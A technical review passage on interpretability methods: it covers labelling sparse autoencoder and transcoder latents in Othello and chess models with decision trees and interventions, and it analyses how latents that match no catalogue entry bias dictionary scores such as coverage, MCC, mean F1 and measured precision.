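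## Methods for labelling the leftover latents

To test whether an unmatched latent is a real feature, researchers first need a description of when it fires. The simplest way to get one is to look at the inputs that activate the latent most strongly and guess what they have in common.

### Reading the strongest activations

This is slow on an Othello board, and the researchers in the 2024 experiment that matched only nine latents could not examine most of the dictionary. Chess positions are easier to read for people who know the game. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder on two middle layers of Maia-3, a model that predicts which move a human player will make. Maia-3 has one token for each of the 64 squares, so every firing of a latent belongs to a particular square. Some latents that were hard to interpret from whole positions became clear once the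 researchers could see the square. The autoencoders in *Playing Dumb* do not show which square a latent fired on, because they were trained on activations averaged over all of Maia-2's tokens.

The transcoder has 8,192 latents, and Monroe and colleagues show the first 20 from each of two layers. The order is arbitrary, so these are close to a random sample. Thirty-eight of the 40 have captions, of which six read "Not interpretable" and one reads "Not fully interpretable". With a sample this small, the true share of uninterpretable latents could be from about 7% to 30%. It may be higher in other layers, since Monroe and colleagues chose these two partly because they seemed the easiest to interpret.

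Many captions describe things missing from the coverage study's chess catalogue. For example, the catalogue includes pins to the king, but one captioned latent fires on a bishop or knight pinned to a rook at the edge of the board.

The captions fit the strongest activations, but nobody measured how well they fit weaker ones. Monroe and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.90. If this means 90% of latents are off on a typical square, the average latent fires on one square in ten, far more often than a caption such as "Enemy rook checking the active player's king" could apply. Weaker activations can also have a different meaning, as with the white-line latent in Othello, which fires weakly for a second line.

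### From activations to a rule

A decision tree uses weak and strong activations alike, and it produces a rule that other people can check. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write a program that answers a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about any position, such as "is F4 mine?" or "did the last move flip D3?". These are the descriptors.
2. Record the latent's activation on positions from many games.
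3. Fit a shallow tree. The algorithm finds the descriptor that best separates high activations from low ones, splits the positions by the answer, and repeats this within each group until it reaches a depth limit.
4. Read off the rule. Each path that ends with the latent on is a series of answers joined by AND. The latent should fire if any such path applies, so the whole rule is an OR of ANDs.
5. Test the rule on new games, not on other positions from the same ones.
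6. Change the latent's activation and check whether the model's moves change as the rule predicts.

A depth limit can lower a tree's score. A latent for a line of five discs needs five questions, but a tree of depth 4 can check only four of the squares. If the fifth square also belongs to the same player in 60% of the positions that pass those four checks, the tree has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.75.

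"Either line" is harder still. If a tree tests F2 to F6 first, that line can fail at five points, and each needs its own copy of the five tests for E2 to E6. The resulting tree for this two-part rule has a depth of 10, 30 tests and six "on" paths. It predicts perfectly, but a reader has to notice that five of the paths all represent the E2 to E6 line.

### Rules for OthelloGPT's neurons

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues applied this procedure to the model's own neurons. They used 320 descriptors, covering the three possible contents of each square, the latest move, and the discs it flipped. They used 6,000 games to fit trees of depth 4 and scored the trees by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree explains. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had an R² above 0.7. The trees also did better than a sparse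 linear model and a standard rule-learning algorithm. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a tree of depth 4 can miss a rule that requires five conditions at once, so some of the other 1,135 neurons may follow simple rules too.

They then replaced the well-explained neurons in several layers at once with the outputs of their trees, and the model's accuracy on legal moves stayed high. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

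A more specific test used two lines of three squares for each of the 60 playable squares, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Either line makes a move to that square legal. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons whose rules fit one of the lines, then compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the other did:

| | Line that fits the rules | Other line |
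|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Cases where it fell below 10% of its original value | 29% | 9% |
| Cases where it fell below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Same, without the 12 squares around the centre | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly have a larger effect on the lines in their rules than on other lines. But in 71% of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

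A rule for when a neuron fires also does not determine what the neuron does. Of the four neurons that best fit the rule "the last move flipped G2", two push the model's record of G2 towards "theirs" and two have other functions.

### Trees for latents on a smaller board

Zhang applied the method to the latents of autoencoders and transcoders for 6-by-6 Othello, with about 700 descriptors and trees of up to depth 10. The additional descriptors cover the six previous moves, the directions of flips, the squares around the latest move, the corners and edges, and totals such as the numbers of discs and legal moves. For each latent, Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99 on validation data, or the highest-scoring tree if none reached that. The published scores come from the same validation data, which probably inflates them slightly, on top of the inflation from balanced samples.

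Some of the labels are easy to understand. One latent in the second transcoder layer fires when there are at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves, and it fires more strongly as the game nears its end. Labels of this quality become rarer in later layers:

| Layer | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
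| First | 58% | 85% | 36% | 50% |
| Second | 17% | 76% | 28% | 61% |
| Third | 10% | 68% | 21% | 64% |
| Fourth | 5% | 49% | 15% | 64% |
| Fifth | 4% | 58% | 10% | 59% |
| Last | 2% | 71% | 7% | 43% |

Zhang concludes that latents become less interpretable with depth. The scores fall steadily at a cut-off of 0.99, but at 0.90 the transcoder's scores recover after the fourth layer and the autoencoder's peak in the middle layers. Even so, Zhang describes most of the trees for the last transcoder layer as moderate fits that are too deep and complex for a person to understand.

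### Latents for squares not yet played

Many of the simplest latents fire until someone plays on a particular square. Zhang tested one in the first transcoder layer that fires until a move to square 19 (the squares are numbered from 0 to 35). Early in one game, the model gave that move a probability of 40.5%. Setting the latent to zero at that step alone reduced the probability to 21.4%. Setting it to zero throughout the game reduced the probability to 8.5% at the same step and below 0.11% a few moves later. Removing a similar autoencoder latent for square 16, in the third layer, had a more consistent effect, reducing the probability of playing there by more than 90% at all 14 steps where the move was legal.

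Discs never leave an Othello board, so for any square outside the centre, "not yet played" and "empty" mean the same thing. Zhang's occupancy descriptors cover each player's discs but not empty squares, so a tree needs two tests to express "empty" and only one to express "not yet played". This probably explains the wording of these labels. Whether such a latent counts as matched depends on whether the catalogue lists empty squares.

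Other interventions had less consistent effects. When Zhang swapped the latents labelled "the latest move is 32" and "the latest move is 18", the probability of a move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. Removing nine latents for an opponent's disc on square 8 raised the probability of a newly legal move from 0.02% to 7.4%, but lowered the probability of moves that should have become illegal only from 25.7% to 21.8%. All six of Zhang's experiments used the same 32-move game and latents that already had a good label. The results support those labels but provide no evidence about the latents that the trees could not explain.

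### Sorting the latents that trees miss

To find out why some trees fail, Zhang compared each one with a random forest and sorted the latents into four groups, using an F1 of 0.9 as the cut-off:

| Zhang's name for the group | Tree succeeds | Forest succeeds | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | yes | yes | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Complex but Explainable | no | yes | 13.3% | 7.7% |
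| DT Superior | yes | no | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Feature Insufficient | no | no | 13.1% | 20.0% |

Zhang reasons that if a forest of 100 trees cannot predict a latent, the descriptors must be missing something, and better descriptors would help more than a better classifier. The autoencoder results fit this conclusion, but the transcoder results do not. Among the transcoder latents, 13.3% were explained by the forest but not by a single tree, about as many as the 13.1% that neither could explain.

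Latents can also end up in the "Feature Insufficient" group for reasons other than missing descriptors. A tree of depth 10 would fail to predict a latent that fires when at least 11 of 20 particular squares are occupied, even with a descriptor for every square. The group would also include artefacts with no consistent meaning, and might include latents with too few examples.

Some descriptors seem to be missing. He et al. found that latents for legal moves were most common in the last MLP sublayer of their Othello model. The descriptors Zhang names include the number and distribution of legal moves, but not whether a particular move is legal. Adding one for each of the 32 playable squares would be an easy way to find out how much of the last layer these descriptors explain.

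The discrepancy in the autoencoder results appears again in the sorting. Single trees pass for 50% of autoencoder latents in Zhang's first analysis and for at least 70% in this one. The transcoder figures are much closer, at 67% and at least 71%.

Zhang's count of distinct rules may explain why the two analyses differ. In the first autoencoder layer, 617 latents have only 312 distinct trees, and 310 latents score above 0.90. If those 310 all have different trees, the other 307 share just two. Over all six layers, 1,387 trees are repeats, close to the gap of roughly 1,430 latents between the two analyses. The first analysis may have given many latents the same useless tree, perhaps because they had few examples, while the second fitted them properly. In that case, 70% would be the better figure.

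This is only a guess, because a repeated tree can also be a good one. In the third transcoder layer, nearly all the repeats come from 29 duplicates of one well-explained latent, which fires when the board is almost full.

### Training on the output alone

Zhang argues that the remaining unexplained latents reflect the model's own representations, not a flaw in the dictionaries. The model predicts legal moves with 99.62% accuracy on its own, and with 99.3% to 99.6% accuracy with any of the twelve dictionaries in place. Zhang takes this as near-perfect reconstruction, which would rule out poor training as the cause.

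Zhang trained the dictionaries only to predict the next move while keeping few latents active. The loss has no term for reproducing the original activations, so a dictionary could change them considerably as long as the later layers still predicted the next move well.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 Small to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. One of these needed 27.5 active latents per token, compared with 69.4 for a standard autoencoder that harmed predictions equally. But the activations in every later layer were much further from the originals, which suggests that the model was computing similar predictions in a different way. Two runs with different random seeds also learned quite different latents, while two standard autoencoders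 learned similar ones. Both problems largely disappeared when Braun and colleagues added a loss term for the activations in later layers, though the autoencoder then needed about nine more active latents.

Zhang's loss compares predictions with the move actually played, so it is less closely tied to the model than a loss that compares them with the original model's output. Othello may still differ from language, which Zhang could check by comparing activations in later layers and repeating the training with another seed.

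Accuracy on legal moves is also an insensitive measure. In the line experiment by Singh and colleagues, switching off neurons reduced the probability of the tested move by more than 90% in 29% of cases, yet overall accuracy fell only from 99.996% to 99.4%.

Zhang's pruning results weaken the argument further. Zhang removed the least active transcoder latents from each layer and found that 2,605 of the 7,907 live latents were enough to keep accuracy at about 99.5%. The published counts imply that at least 1,224 of the 1,906 latents without a tree above 0.90 could be removed. The model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about most of the unexplained latents. Some may still matter in rare positions, since the pruning removed the latents that fire least.

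Testing a transcoder on its own sublayer would not be conclusive either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that transcoders can approximate a sublayer's output fairly well and still change the whole model's predictions more than simplified versions of the original neurons do. A transcoder may also produce the right output by a different mechanism from the sublayer's. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, which is to train the transcoder to match both the sublayer's output and how that output changes with the input.

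### Starting from a concept

Klotz and colleagues developed a group matching method for image models that starts from a concept rather than a latent and looks for groups of latents that match it together. The method can give a partial label to a latent that matches nothing alone. They tested it on bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, allowing up to 20 latents per attribute. Half of the attributes needed five or fewer latents, and very few needed more than ten.

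The images that activated each group most strongly also revealed faulty labels. The images for "striped breast" fitted the description, but the dataset had the wrong label for at least one of them. For "orange upperparts", three of the top four images were correctly labelled negative, because the birds were orange underneath. The latents had responded to the colour but not its location. Both kinds of error lower the match score, and Klotz and colleagues could tell them apart only by looking at the images.

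The matches were tested with pairs of generated pictures that differed in one attribute, to see whether the matched latents switched on or off. For TopK autoencoders trained on the bird photographs, match scores rose until the dictionary reached 2,048 latents, but the latents' response to the changed attribute peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. With more latents to choose from, the method found groups that fitted the labels better but tracked the attributes less well.

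Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of the latents that match no attribute capture backgrounds or low-level visual properties that the model needs, but they have not tested this.

### The cost of a larger vocabulary

Adding descriptors, like adding latents, produces more matches by chance. Zhang fitted a tree to any latent with at least three positions where it fired and three where it did not. An unrelated descriptor that is true half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of separating six such positions perfectly, so about 22 of 700 independent descriptors would do so. If the validation data contain only one position of each kind, a quarter of these false rules will also pass validation. With 30 positions of each kind, a single unrelated descriptor has practically no chance of separating them perfectly, but a tree of depth 10 can combine up to 1,023 questions and may still fit by chance.

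Trees need a baseline too, like the untrained autoencoder that Klotz and colleagues use. One option is to pair each latent's activations with positions from a different game at the same move number. Any remaining score would come from chance or from the stage of the game. Zhang reports no such baseline.

A deep tree can also predict a latent's activity accurately but explain very little. Zhang found a latent in the second transcoder layer whose tree has eight levels and an F1 of 0.991. The tree combines the history of the game, the board and the latest flips. Switching this latent off at one step raised the model's total probability for legal moves from 75% to 91%. Zhang takes this to mean that not every latent helps at every step, but the tree doesn't explain why removing the latent improves the predictions. In the fifth layer, 74% of the transcoder latents that count as interpretable need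 trees five to ten levels deep.

Well-chosen descriptors can make trees shallower. The line patterns that make a move legal are good candidates, because OthelloGPT has neurons that detect them. The counting method that gave 1,036 patterns on the full board gives 360 on Zhang's board. Adding these 360 patterns would make the vocabulary about 50% larger, but a tree would then need one question instead of at least three to describe a latent that detects one of them.

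## How unmatched latents change recovery scores

Some latents will match nothing no matter how many descriptors researchers add. Most scores for a whole dictionary either ignore these latents or count them as mistakes, and either choice can rank a worse dictionary above a better one.

### What each score does with an unmatched latent

Karvonen and colleagues' coverage and board reconstruction scores don't count unmatched latents. Adding thousands of meaningless latents to a dictionary would therefore lower neither score, unless some of them passed the precision test by luck.

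SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with 16,384 planted features, includes a score that counts every latent. For latent j, whose decoder direction is wⱼ, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the planted feature with the closest direction dᵢ:

i*(j) = argmaxᵢ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

They then treat the latent as a detector of that feature and average over all N latents:

mean F1 = (1/N) · Σⱼ F1(latent j ; feature i*(j))

A latent that reflects no known feature is still scored against the nearest one, which it detects badly, and this lowers the average. This is fair on planted data, where the list of features is complete. In Othello, the same formula would count a good latent for "the last move flipped D3" as a failure if the list included only who owns each disc.

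Another of their scores, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs latents with features one to one. With K features,

MCC = (1/min(N, K)) · Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|, summed over the pairs

An algorithm pairs latents with features to make their total similarity as large as possible. A bad latent's effect on the score depends on whether there are more latents or more features. The standard SynthSAEBench dictionary has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so every latent has a partner and a bad one lowers the average. Even a random direction adds about 0.15 to the sum, because one of the features will happen to lie that close to it. In Othello, latents far outnumber the listed properties, so most would have no partner and no effect on the score.

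| Score | Effect of adding an unmatched latent |
|---|---|
| Coverage | cannot lower it |
| Board reconstruction | none |
| Mean F1 over latents | usually lowers it |
| MCC, with fewer latents than features | usually lowers it |
| MCC, with more latents than features | cannot lower it |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, which is the number of different features that are nearest to at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. Uniqueness falls when several latents are nearest to the same feature, but it can stay high when latents are meaningless. Even if all 4,096 latents pointed in random directions, most would be nearest to different features, and uniqueness would be about 0.88.

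Some studies report the share of known features that have a matching latent. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with 256 planted features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but only 0.42% of the features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The typical feature's best similarity was only between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, so the strict cut-off is not the main reason for the low score. Because the features were planted, the score shows a real failure by the autoencoders, but the same score from a chess model could also mean that the catalogue of known features described the model badly.

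### Precision with an incomplete catalogue

Suppose a dictionary has N live latents. Of these, m match the catalogue, u represent real features that the catalogue omits, and the rest are artefacts. If all the matches are correct,

measured precision = m/N

true precision = (m + u)/N

The measured value is too low by u/N. This error differs between dictionaries, so it can change their order:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
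|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 1,000 | 400 |
| Matched | 300 | 200 |
| Real but unlisted | 500 | 20 |
| Artefacts | 200 | 180 |
| Measured precision | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| True precision | 0.80 | 0.55 |

B appears to lead by 0.20, but A is actually ahead by 0.25. The order reverses because A's error (0.50) exceeds B's (0.05) by 0.45, which is more than B's apparent lead. Mean F1 also wrongly ranks B above A. If matched latents had an F1 of 0.9 and all others 0.1, A would average 0.34 and B 0.50.

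A large dictionary is at a disadvantage in measured precision even if every latent represents a real feature, because the catalogue has too few properties to match them all. Training a smaller dictionary would raise the measured precision without improving any latent.

A would probably score higher on coverage, because it has matches for more properties. But its lead would be just as large if all 700 of its unmatched latents were artefacts.

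*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) made this kind of error with a language model. The study took the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia-70M and tested which helped to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. It selected 129 (25%) and described the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. The catalogue in effect contained only review sentiment, so a latent for dates or actors' names would have failed the test however well it tracked them.

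### How much credit a combination deserves

Dictionary A's true precision also depends on how one counts composed latents, such as the one for a line of five white discs. Suppose 400 of A's 500 unlisted latents and 10 of B's 20 are combinations of listed properties. If each combination earns a credit of w, between 0 and 1,

precision of A = (300 + 100 + 400w)/1,000 = 0.40 + 0.40w

precision of B = (200 + 10 + 10w)/400 = 0.525 + 0.025w

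| Credit for a combination | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 (partly right) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 1 (right) | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The two are equal at w = 1/3, and A is better for anyone who values a combination at more than a third of a single feature.

Existing scores already set the credit for an unmatched latent implicitly. Board reconstruction uses the hypothetical line latent from earlier for all five of its squares. If MCC paired the latent with one of those squares, it would contribute its cosine similarity of 0.45, while mean F1 would give it only 0.10. Lowering the credit from 0.45 to 0.10 moves B ahead of A.

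The right value of w depends on what the dictionary is for. If the goal is to describe the model's own features, a sensible w is the share of composed latents that the model itself computes. Researchers could estimate this share by running the intervention tests described earlier on a sample. A line latent is useful for reading the board whether or not the model computes it, but it is nearly useless for changing the owner of one disc, because an edit would disturb the other four squares.

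### Scores that rise by chance

Ignoring unmatched latents also biases the score, but in the opposite direction. Coverage uses the best score among many candidate latents, which can be high by chance.

Suppose a property holds in 50 of 1,000 positions, and each latent fires on 50 positions chosen at random. A single latent will average an F1 of 0.05. The best of 128 such latents will average about 0.14, and the best of 8,192 about 0.19, although none of them tracks the property. A larger sample reduces this inflation of the best score. With 100,000 positions and the same proportions, the best of 8,192 would score only about 0.06. Researchers could also choose the best latent on one set of games and score it on another.

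More data does not help with a latent that is always on. If a property holds in a fraction p of positions, such a latent has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

An always-on latent has an F1 of 0.40 when the property holds 25% of the time, 0.67 when it holds 50% of the time, and 0.95 when it holds 90% of the time. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, warn about this case and give a rule for choosing a cut-off. An F1 of α guarantees that precision and recall are both at least α/(2 − α), which is 0.67 for their usual cut-off of 0.8. An always-on latent can therefore pass only if the property holds at least two-thirds of the time. No Othello square holds one player's disc that often in typical play, but "the player has a queen" could easily be that common in chess.

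These effects combine in the untrained autoencoders that Klotz and colleagues use as a baseline, whose match scores rose steadily from 128 to 4,096 latents, for both single latents and groups. After they subtracted this baseline, larger dictionaries did not always score higher. On the bird photographs, with activations from the image model CLIP, the best Matryoshka dictionary had 256 latents and the best BatchTopK dictionary had 512.

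On the board games, Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096, although older measures showed no difference. They took this as evidence that their scores detect real improvements. They may be right, but coverage should rise somewhat anyway with twice as many latents to choose from. Scoring an untrained dictionary of each size would show how much. Board reconstruction is less affected by this, because a latent that matches by luck produces errors in the separate set of test games.

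Subtracting a baseline can also change which game scores higher. Othello has slightly higher coverage than chess, but after subtracting the scores from models with random weights, chess scores 0.37 and Othello 0.25. If the Othello figures are too low because of the division by 192 that Cao and colleagues found, the two games are about equal.

The difference is useful for comparing dictionaries, but it does not measure how much an autoencoder has learned. If a latent has an F1 of 0.9 and an always-on latent would score 0.4, it does not follow that 0.4 of the 0.9 is due to chance. Subtraction also does not correct for real features that the catalogue omits.

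Counting matches across a whole dictionary adds another source of false positives. Comparing 8,192 latents with 128 properties requires about a million tests. If one unrelated pair in 1,000 passes, there will be about 1,000 false matches.

Enkhbayar's method controls this kind of error. It gives each latent a "knockoff", a set of fake activations that are correlated with the other latents in the same way but carry no extra information about the label. A classifier then receives both versions, and the latent's score W is the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's. Unrelated latents should be equally likely to have positive and negative scores, so the number of strongly negative ones indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. Enkhbayar chose the cut-off τ as the lowest value for which

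(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −τ) / (number with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1

With 129 latents selected, at most 11 can have had equally strong negative scores. The method is designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, but that guarantee assumes normally distributed activations, which is doubtful for latents that are often zero. The method also doesn't limit how many real latents it misses, so rejecting the other 383 latents doesn't show that they are all unrelated to the label.

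### Bounds and random samples

If nobody has examined the unmatched latents, we know only that true precision lies between m/N and 1, and in these examples that range is too wide to be much use. The range is 0.30 to 1.00 for dictionary A and 0.50 to 1.00 for B, so it does not show which is better. It is 0.01 to 1.00 for the 2024 Othello autoencoder, and 0.50 to 1.00 for Zhang's autoencoders at an F1 cut-off of 0.90.

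A random sample narrows them quickly. Suppose researchers draw 100 of A's 700 unmatched latents, test each one carefully and find that 71 are real. If s is the real share in a sample of n latents, the estimate and its 95% range are

precision ≈ m/N + (1 − m/N) · s

range ≈ ± 1.96 · (1 − m/N) · √(s(1 − s)/n)

For A this gives a precision of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.71, or about 0.80, with a range of 0.73 to 0.86. If 10 of 100 latents from B are real, its precision is about 0.55, with a range of 0.52 to 0.58. Labelling 200 latents is enough to rank the dictionaries correctly. Halving the width of a range takes about four times as many labels.

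The range accounts for sampling error but not labelling mistakes. Researchers can check for these mistakes by mixing in latents from an autoencoder trained on a model with random weights, without telling the labellers which they are. If the labellers accept 20% of these as real features, they probably accept some artefacts from A too. Assuming that they recognise every real feature and accept 20% of artefacts, the share of real features in A's sample is (0.71 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.64, and A's precision falls to about 0.75.

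No published study appears to have sampled the unmatched latents of an Othello or chess dictionary in this way. The closest example is the 40 Maia-3 latents that Monroe and colleagues displayed, but those come from the whole dictionary.

### Hiding part of the list

People who evaluate search engines have a similar problem. A test collection contains documents, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Nobody can judge half a million documents for every query, so assessors judge only those that some existing systems ranked highly. The usual scores count every unjudged document as irrelevant, just as measured precision counts every unlisted feature as an error.

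Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, measured the effect of missing relevance judgements by hiding some they already had. They used three collections from TREC, a series of retrieval evaluations, with 73 to 124 sets of search results for each. They kept random subsets of the judgements, from 90% down to 1%, and ranked the search systems again each time. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, and treated rankings with a τ above 0.9 as equivalent. As they removed judgements, the usual scores fell and the rankings eventually changed.

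They also proposed a score, bpref, that uses only judged documents. For a query with R relevant documents,

bpref = (1/R) · Σᵣ (1 − nᵣ/R)

where nᵣ is the number of documents judged irrelevant that the system ranked above relevant document r, counting only the first R irrelevant ones. A variant for queries with few relevant documents kept τ above 0.9 until half the judgements were gone in the noisiest collection, and until three-quarters were gone in another.

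Bpref needs documents that someone has judged irrelevant, so it does not carry over directly to autoencoders, where a catalogue can identify matches but not artefacts. Labelling a sample of the unmatched latents provides the missing judgements, but pooling them with the matches overstates precision. For dictionary A, 371 of the 400 judged latents are real (300 matches and 71 from the sample), which would give a precision of 0.93 instead of 0.80. Matches are over-represented because all of them count as judged, compared with only one in seven of the unmatched latents. The formula for the sample corrects for this.

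Researchers could easily repeat the experiment with planted features by hiding part of the feature list, scoring several dictionaries against the rest, and comparing the resulting ranking with the ranking from the full list. No one appears to have published this for sparse autoencoders.

Which features they hid would matter a great deal. If they hid a random share h, each dictionary would lose about the same share of its matches:

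measured precision ≈ (1 − h) × true precision

This would lower all the scores but, apart from noise, leave their order unchanged. In the example with A and B, the order reversed because the catalogue omitted 63% of A's real features and only 9% of B's. Real catalogues are probably uneven in this way, because people list what they can easily name. A realistic test would hide whole kinds of features, such as the most specific ones in each hierarchy.

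Retrieval researchers have met this problem too. Buckley and Voorhees warned that bpref might misjudge a good system that finds documents for new reasons, because fewer of its results were likely to have been judged. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007) took judgements biased towards some systems and used them to build an unbiased set automatically. They evaluated systems more accurately with this set than with bpref, especially when there were many judgements but a strong bias. A similar method for latents would need to use the features researchers have already confirmed to predict which unlisted ones are real.

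### What an audit of current benchmarks found

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) came closest to the hidden-list experiment. It audited SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for language-model autoencoders, partly by rebuilding some of the tests on SynthSAEBench. The autoencoders had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Tests on the other 12,288 features served as a control, because a good score on a feature the dictionary does not track is suspicious. The audit varied the features being tested, but it did not show how an incomplete list would change the ranking of dictionaries.

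Chanin compared three kinds of test with MCC and mean F1, using 35 autoencoders:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on the k most useful latents for a concept.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important to one concept's classifier and checks whether classifiers for related concepts suffer less.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on two concepts that always occur together, removes the latents linked to the unwanted one, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

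The table gives rank correlations, for which 1 means that two scores put the autoencoders in the same order:

| Test | With MCC | With mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combinations of common and rare features | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

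Sparse probing did best, but it has a weakness that is relevant to coverage, since both pick out the most useful latents and ignore the rest. With 16 latents, probing accuracy on single common features was above 0.99 for nearly every trained autoencoder, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test that can choose a few latents out of thousands may be so easy that mediocre dictionaries score about as well as good ones.

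With 100 latents removed, TPP tracked MCC better on features the dictionaries were not expected to learn (0.75) than on features they were expected to learn (0.46). Chanin suspects that TPP responds to latents that mix features. With 10 latents removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Both scores could also fall as training went on. Chanin advises against using either.

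The audit also measured noise by running each test five times on the same autoencoder. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the mean for the most reliable version of sparse probing and 23% for TPP with 50 latents removed. For a harder comparison, Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoder designs from three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished differences between the designs from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The audit did not test coverage or board reconstruction, so nobody knows how large a difference in either score must be to exceed random variation.

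### Comparing with a supervised dictionary

Makelov and colleagues ask whether an autoencoder's latents can do the same job as a dictionary built from known attributes, so they don't need to determine which latents match.

Their main task comes from GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of them appears first. For each value of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues calculated a vector:

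u(next name = Mary) = average activation when the next name is Mary − overall average

The activation for any prompt is approximately the overall average plus three such vectors, one per attribute. Swapping one vector for another changes one attribute, which provides a standard for judging the autoencoders.

To make the same change with an autoencoder, they removed one latent from the original activation and added one from the target. They chose the pair that brought the activation closest to the target, whether or not the latents had labels. They then checked whether the model made the same prediction as it did with the target activation. In a second version, they instead chose the latents with the highest F1 for the attribute.

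Among autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts, standard L1 autoencoders did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK autoencoders and gated ones (which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) were competitive, especially when latents could be chosen freely. This suggests that choosing latents by F1 misses some useful ones. L1 autoencoders trained on general text did even worse than those trained on the task's prompts. Results on other tasks varied. In a task about comparing years, swapping two latents was enough to match the target's prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. In another small language model, changing as many as eight latents fell short of the supervised edit.

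A composed latent could cheat on this test. With about 100,000 latents, a dictionary could have one for every combination of the three attributes and make any edit with a single swap, replacing all the information at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. If latent i has activation fᵢ and direction uᵢ, its share is

weight(i) = (fᵢuᵢ) · (x̂ − b) / ‖x̂ − b‖²

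where x̂ is the reconstruction and b the decoder's offset. The shares add up to 1, and a latent for the full combination would account for all of it. A good edit changes the prediction while removing little.

The researchers also found that match scores can mislead. At one attention head, the name that should come next and the repeated name affected the model's answer by similar amounts, but the autoencoders mostly learned latents for the first. With the best settings, 85% of the names that should come next had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 10% of the repeated names. When the researchers shrank the vectors for the names that should come next, latents for more of the repeated names appeared. Low coverage can therefore mean that a feature has a smaller vector than other features, even if the model relies on it just as much.

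At the same head, the autoencoders split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more latents. Each fired on a small group of prompts with no obvious shared meaning. Most of these latents would match nothing in a catalogue, and a reader would probably call them artefacts, although together they carry a real attribute. Makelov and colleagues note that the split may be part of the best sparse description of the activations.

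The approach still depends on people choosing the attributes, and latents for anything else do not affect the result. Finding good attributes for each new task also takes considerable work, though less for Othello. Researchers could use the edits by Nanda and colleagues to produce a target activation with one disc changed, then measure how few latents they need to swap to reach it and how much the swap disturbs the rest of the board.
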